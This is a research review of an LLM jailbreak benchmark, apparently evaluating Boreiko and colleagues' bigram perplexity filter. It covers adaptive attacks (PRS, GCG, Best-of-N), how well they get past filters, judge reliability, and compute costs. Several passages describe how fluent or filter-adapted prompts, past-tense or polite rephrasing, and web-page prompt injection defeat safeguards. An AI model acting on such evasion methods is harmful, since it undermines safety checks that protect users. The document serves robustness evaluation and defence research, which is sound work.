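A bigram perplexity score is easier to explain than a neural one. A researcher can take a rejected prompt, find the bigrams that raised its score, and look up how often each one occurs and in which part of Dolma. Boreiko and colleagues did this for the prompts that the attacks produced and found that effective attacks use infrequent bigrams. Some of these never occur in the corpus, while others are rare overall but typical of one source, such as Reddit or code.

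One possible explanation is that safety training uses mostly ordinary prose, and that a model refuses less reliably when a request looks like something else. If so, developers could use the attribution to decide which kinds of text to add to that training. But the counts show only that successful prompts contain rare pairs, not that those pairs caused the model to comply. PRS's original prompts almost never passed the filter, yet PRS did nearly as well when it had to avoid the most improbable text, which suggests that the rarest pairs were not essential. Testing whether rare pairs cause compliance would require varying how rare they are while holding everything else about the prompts fixed.

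In their summary for a general audience, Boreiko and colleagues describe the finding as being about infrequent words, which differs slightly from what the filter measures. The filter responds to rare pairs of tokens, even when both tokens are common.

### Tightening the threshold

A provider that finds an 82% success rate unacceptable could lower the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7b, one of the older models in the benchmark, and found that a tight enough threshold limits even an attack that adapts to it. When the threshold accepted only 95% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate.

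The stricter filter rejects one natural text in 20, compared with one in 1,000 before. A service that receives a million legitimate messages a day would wrongly reject about 50,000 of them instead of 1,000. People who paste in long documents would run into the filter more often than people who ask short questions, because a prompt of n tokens has n − 7 windows and one bad window is enough for rejection.

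Few providers would accept these losses when the attack still succeeds on up to a quarter of requests. The experiment also covers only one model, and the benefit may be smaller on others. It is more useful for measuring how quickly an attack weakens as its text has to become more ordinary. An attack that kept its success rate at every threshold would be more worrying than PRS, because no filter of this type could stop it.

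### Text in other languages

The filter is meant to accept 99.9% of natural text, but this rate holds only for text similar to Dolma, the mainly English dataset used for the N-gram counts. Boreiko and colleagues translated the *HarmBench* requests into other languages and ran them through the filter without any attack. The requests are harmful but plainly worded, so a filter that measures only how natural a text is should let them pass.

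| Language | Plainly worded requests rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0% |

If the test used all 300 requests, these figures correspond to 1, 87, 206 and 0 rejections. The German and Finnish results are expected because the counts come mostly from English text. Everyday pairs in those languages are rare in the corpus, so the filter treats normal sentences like gibberish. A provider that used this filter unchanged would reject most requests in Finnish.

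The Chinese result is stranger, possibly because of how the text is split into tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), which studies a different filter, shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits a three-character Chinese phrase into six tokens. If something similar happens here, many of the pairs are two pieces of the same character, and the first piece makes the second easy to predict. The zero would then mean that the filter hardly constrains Chinese text, and attack rates in Chinese under the same threshold would not be comparable with the English ones.

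The obvious fix is to count pairs and set a threshold separately for each language. Until someone does that, the benchmark compares only attacks in English.

This weakness is common among perplexity filters. NVIDIA warns that its filters suit only English and will wrongly reject significantly more text in other languages and more computer code. Zychlinski and Kainan's method misclassified Chinese and Arabic as encoded text, so they had to add a second tokenizer.

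### Later evidence on perplexity filters

Filters of this general type are in use, and they catch gibberish. NVIDIA offers two, one of which computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt. The documentation reports that it detects 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts with 0.04% false positives. That detection rate follows from the choice of threshold, which is the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 prompts. The prompts were also presumably not adapted to the filter. In Boreiko's benchmark, the success rate of unadapted GCG also fell to about zero, but the adapted version recovered nearly all of its success, which suggests that a high detection rate on unadapted prompts can mean little.

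NVIDIA's other filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and rejects high values, so it tends to flag prompts that are long and fluent, as many legitimate prompts are. It detects 31% of jailbreaks in a mixed collection and wrongly flags 7.4% of the other prompts, over 70 times the 0.1% that Boreiko and his co-authors allowed.

Zychlinski and Kainan cite the bigram model as an existing safeguard and propose a filter that needs even less computation. Tokenizers have single tokens for common words but split unusual strings into short pieces, so the filter only computes the average number of characters per token. On about 120,000 prompts, it distinguished ordinary English from text in simple codes and ciphers with at least 99.7% accuracy for each of four tokenizers. Neural perplexity separated the two groups less clearly. Zychlinski and Kainan did not compare their filter with the bigram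 filter or test it on attacks written in normal language.

These filters fail against fluent attacks. Wang and colleagues tested a neural perplexity filter against nine types of attack. It let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt of the other eight types. The average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 23.9% with the filter and 23.7% without it, though the filter scored best of all the defences at leaving harmless prompts alone. In an audit of six defences, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected jailbreak prompts that read as normal requests. Their perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. This result was close to guaranteed because they selected the prompts for fluency, but they took them from more than 40 public sources, which means such prompts are easy to find.

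None of these studies used bigram counts, and a whole-prompt neural score is a weaker test than a rolling window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how much the window helps, using 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 attack prompts matched so that the two groups had similar overall perplexity. With whole-prompt perplexity, the chance that a random attack prompt scored higher than a random harmless one was between 0.46 and 0.51 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing. The matching made this result almost inevitable. With the best windowed version, the chance was between 0.77 and 0.91.

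The best window was 1, 10 or 15 tokens long, depending on the model, while windows of 20 did consistently worse because they mixed too much harmless text with the attack. Boreiko's eight-token window is within the range that worked, although these tests used neural scores and non-overlapping windows. Alshaalan and Rodrigues then did slightly better with no fixed window. Their detector adds up small deviations in the model's uncertainty from one token to the next and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. A long run of mildly unusual text can trigger it even if no short stretch stands out, whereas a bigram filter with a lenient threshold would miss such text. They did not test the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

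## What a fair robustness test requires

Boreiko and colleagues want robustness tests to use strong attacks adapted to the test's rules, measure the resources each attack uses, and check the judge's verdicts against human judgments. They also want testers to avoid treating a model as secure just because attacking it takes a lot of resources. The best evidence for using strong attacks comes from the history of their own paper.

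### Strong attacks and low scores

In the October 2024 preprint, the PRS attack succeeded on 16% of requests to Meta's open-weight model Llama3.1-8b without the filter, and on 28% when adapted to the filter. In the 2025 version, the figures were 97% and 96%. The researchers had reimplemented PRS with new settings in between, but they do not attribute the rise to any particular change. Since the model was the same, the low figures in 2024 reflected the test rather than the model's robustness.

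*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, presented as a talk at a 2024 workshop, reported in its abstract that even thoroughly adapted attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate, and inferred that current models were less prone to attack than people had believed. A year later, PRS averaged 82% under the filter. The 2025 abstract omits the 40% figure but keeps a milder form of the inference, that success rates are lower than earlier work presented.

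In the 2024 figures, PRS did worse without the filter (16%) than with it (28%). Every prompt that passes the filter is also allowed when there is no filter, so the best possible attack can't do worse without one. The unrestricted search was therefore missing prompts that work.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe similar sanity checks from image research. An attack with more computation should succeed more often, and an attacker with no limits should always succeed, since they can replace the image with another one. If a defence survives an unlimited attacker, the test is flawed. The second check doesn't carry over to language models, because automated attacks often fail on them even without limits. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that current attacks probably overestimate robustness.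 They cite success rates near 100% from attacks that combine hand-designed prompts with automated search, as PRS does.

Barring mistakes by the judge, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. Requiring strong attacks is difficult because nobody can say when an attack is strong enough. A critic can always ask for one more attempt, and adapting an attack takes skilled work.

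As a partial solution, Schwinn and colleagues suggest that developers train a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a particular hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful prompt exists, so if a search failed, they would know the search was too weak. This would be a good way to compare search algorithms, but it would be less informative about jailbreaks, since finding one exact trigger may be much harder than finding any of the many wordings that get past a model's safety training.

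### Counting cost in FLOPs

Boreiko and colleagues measure an attack's computation in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Running time, a common measure, depends on the hardware, and a count of queries doesn't account for the length of each query or the size of the model.

They estimate it from the size of the models and the amount of text processed. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token:

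FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 tokens of text, this gives 7 × 10¹² operations. Attacks that also compute gradients need a backward pass, which adds about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If an attack uses a second model to write its prompts, that model's operations count too.

The estimate covers only the computation done while the attack runs. A prompt copied from a website therefore adds almost nothing to it, however long its inventor worked on the prompt, and neither does the hand-written part of PRS. The figures suit comparisons between searches that start from scratch, but they can greatly understate the total effort behind a ready-made attack. They also don't measure how visible the attack is. Operations on the attacker's own computer count the same as operations on the provider's servers, although the provider can see only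 the latter and could block the account.

In 2024 the threat model included a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOPs per attack. The 2025 version has no such limit and reports the FLOPs used alongside the success rate. This seems better, because any single limit is arbitrary. With the 7-billion-parameter model above, 10¹⁹ FLOPs allow about 1.4 million passes over 500 tokens, which is far more than a casual user would attempt but well within reach of a small company. Readers can now apply whatever limit fits the attacker they worry about. But with two numbers per attack, the benchmark no longer gives a single ranking. If one attack succeeds slightly more often but uses a hundred times the compute, which is stronger depends on how much compute the attacker has.

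### When a defence is only expensive

A hard limit can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If the defence slows each step of an attack, the attacker reaches the limit after fewer steps, so the measured success rate falls even if the defence blocks nothing.

Boreiko and colleagues tested this on 50 requests with two filters, their bigram filter and one based on the perplexity that the language model assigns to the prompt. The second filter requires running a neural network to check each candidate. The adapted attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but it used a median of 5.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the bigram filter and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ with the model's perplexity, about 4.5 times as many.

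The equal success rates are imprecise because the test used only 50 requests. A rate of 62% is 31 successes, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The attack on the neural filter also ran for fewer steps, so a full-length run might have succeeded more often and would presumably have used more compute. The experiment does show that a filter can make an attack require several times more compute without stopping it on most requests.

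A defender could reply that making attacks more expensive is useful in itself. Most security works this way. A good lock only has to take longer to open than a burglar is willing to spend. The strength of this reply depends on how much time and money an attack takes. The table converts the figures into both, assuming a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| | FLOPs | Time | Price |
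|---|---|---|---|
| Median attack, bigram filter | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes | $0.29 |
| Median attack, model's own perplexity | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes | $1.30 |
| The 2024 limit | 10¹⁹ | 28 hours | $56 |

An extra dollar per request will hardly deter anyone who wants to do serious harm. It might put off someone who is merely curious, but that person is more likely to copy an existing prompt than to run a search. The defender has to run the neural filter on every customer message, while the attacker pays once for a prompt that may work many times. Cost would be a real defence if it rose by a factor of thousands, rather than 4.5, and the attacker had to pay it again for each request.

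Researchers can also miss weak defences when testing them takes too many resources. According to Schwinn and colleagues, adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences in earlier robustness research, often because the defence had only made the attacker's optimisation harder. They doubt that this will happen again with language models, because attacks on them take so much computation and labour that few outsiders will re-test a published defence. A defence that is hard to test might then keep its good reputation because nobody has the resources to check it. This is a strong reason to report how much computation and labour an evaluation used, even if one accepts that these demands deter some attackers.

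### Checking the judge against people

The success rate also depends on the judge. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and compared several judges with those labels. The judges' accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, and the share of harmful answers they missed varied widely.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. If a is the true success rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

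measured success rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. One judge misses ten of the 20 harmful answers and flags no harmless ones, so it reports a 10% success rate. Another catches all 20 but also flags ten harmless answers, so it reports 30%. Both judges are 90% accurate. If a stronger attack succeeds on 80 requests and the judges' error rates stay the same, the first reports 40% and the second about 83%. A judge that looks acceptable on weak attacks can therefore badly understate the success rate of a strong one.

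*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026; corresponding author Leo Schwinn) is a much larger audit with a more pessimistic conclusion. It tests four judges on answers from four open-weight models to 100 *HarmBench* requests, sent either directly or through one of four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and those rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges on average did only slightly better than a coin flip.

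This doesn't contradict the 0.77 to 0.92 in the jailbreak paper, because the two samples are very different. To save labour, the audit included only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify, before the four judges were tested. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful. (The paper says 22% were harmless, but its own counts show the reverse.) The audit therefore measures how well judges classify hard cases, and it can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

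Hard cases matter because some attacks produce many of them. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's verdicts to steer its search, so it may find harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags instead of harmful ones. The audit found that much of the reported success, especially for Best-of-N, came from such false positives.

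*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. With a precision of 50%, a reported 80% becomes 40%. This corrects for false alarms but not for misses, so the corrected rate can be too low. It also requires labels for each combination of attack and model, since the audit found that precision varies between them. The audit includes a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. Testing only on these would make results more reliable but would leave out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

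The audit's human raters looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge that scores responses on usable information would disagree with the raters about those instructions without being faulty. Boreiko and colleagues' requirement is still sound, but the labels need a stated definition of harm, and some of the labeled examples should come from the attacks under study.

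### Synthetic street scenes for object detectors

An average can also hide failures on cases missing from the test set. Boreiko's work on object detectors addresses this problem. An object detector finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each, and a self-driving car may rely on one to detect pedestrians. The detector's average accuracy may be high even if it regularly misses, say, dark cars seen from the side at the edge of the road.

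Real photographs are unlikely to show which combinations of attributes make an object detector fail. Ten positions, eight orientations, five sizes, ten colours and ten backgrounds already make 40,000 combinations, and most of them will be missing from any ordinary test set. A simulator can produce all of them, but somebody has to build its objects and streets by hand. An image generator takes less work, but its images match precise instructions less reliably. The SCROD pipeline (2023), by Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, combines the two approaches to produce street scenes automatically while controlling the details of the objects in them. A tester can then vary one attribute, hold the others fixed and see when the detector fails.

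BEV2EGO, their 2024 successor to SCROD, handles complete scenes with several objects. The user lays out the scene on an overhead map, and the pipeline turns it into the view from a car, with objects placed to fit the road. A generative model fills in the surroundings. Boreiko and his co-authors also built a benchmark for choosing that model, and used the pipeline to compare several leading detectors. They found that the conditions that caused errors differed between detectors.

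This resembles the property-based threat model for text, because neither search starts from one original input. In their 2023 work on rare subgroups, Metzen, Boreiko and others explicitly treated the search over text descriptions of images as an adversarial attack.

It is harder to show that the errors also occur on real images. A detector may miss a synthetic car because of its orientation, or because the generator left an odd edge around it. Comparing two synthetic images that differ only in orientation removes some of this doubt, since both probably have similar flaws. But the generator may draw unusual orientations less well, and those are the cases of interest. The most convincing check is to collect real photographs of the suspected failure case, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* did for ImageNet. For very rare combinations, that may mean staging the scene. Until someone does this,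 an error found by SCROD or BEV2EGO is a good reason to investigate a detector, but it doesn't show how often the detector will fail on the road.

The 2022 workshop paper *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* argues that researchers using existing test sets should report worst-case measures as well as overall accuracy, which can hide classes on which a classifier does very badly.

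### Test questions in the training data

A test may also be unfair if the model saw the questions during training. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* (2025), which ML Anthology credits to Sebastian Bordt, Suraj Srinivas, Boreiko and Ulrike von Luxburg, examines how much this matters for tests of ability. The researchers trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that included benchmark questions, some repeated as many as 144 times. With roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the usual compute-efficient recommendation, even slight contamination raised scores. With more than five times that amount, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times. Many modern models train on that much text, so a few leaked questions need not invalidate a benchmark. A leak late in training is more worrying because the model has little time left to forget it.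 The experiments used questions with correct answers, so they do not show whether training on published jailbreak requests makes a model look safer than it is.

### Simpler tests or broader ones

Schwinn and colleagues agree with much of this programme. They want open models, shared code, public leaderboards and tests that other teams can repeat. They also complain that attacks on language models usually face no limit on the input. The bigram filter is one way to set such a limit.

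Schwinn and colleagues disagree with the approach taken in the jailbreak benchmark to what should be measured. *HarmBench* covers many kinds of harm, and a judge has to assess all of them. Schwinn and colleagues would test one narrow behaviour at a time, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than a judge can recognise harmful advice. Another option is to measure how far the attack raises the probability of a chosen response, which needs no judge. Given how poorly judges did in the 2026 audit, these tests are attractive for research on search algorithms. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know whether attacks can elicit dangerous advice and can't infer that from a test for slurs.

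Schwinn and colleagues discuss this objection themselves. They note that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, has been enough to jailbreak most leading models, and that people discovered this, not automated attacks. Such prompts are fluent and would normally pass the bigram filter, so the threat model allows them. A benchmark misses them only if none of its attacks searches for them. Adding people or stronger models as attackers would help find them.

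The benchmark does not cover conversations over several turns, which its rules exclude, or misuse of an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or running code. An attacker might split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read. A judge that reads only the agent's final answer could miss the harm done by its actions. The benchmark also leaves out defences that real services have, including filters on the model's answers and monitoring of users' accounts, so its success rates could be too high for such a service as well as too low.

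A test can't cover all of this and remain easy to compare. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, met a similar difficulty with defences meant to survive changes users make to the model. They found that evaluations can easily make these defences look more durable than they are, and they advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. By that standard, Boreiko and colleagues' figures apply only to single messages sent to particular open models under particular attacks. The claim in the 2024 abstract about how prone current models are to attack was much broader.
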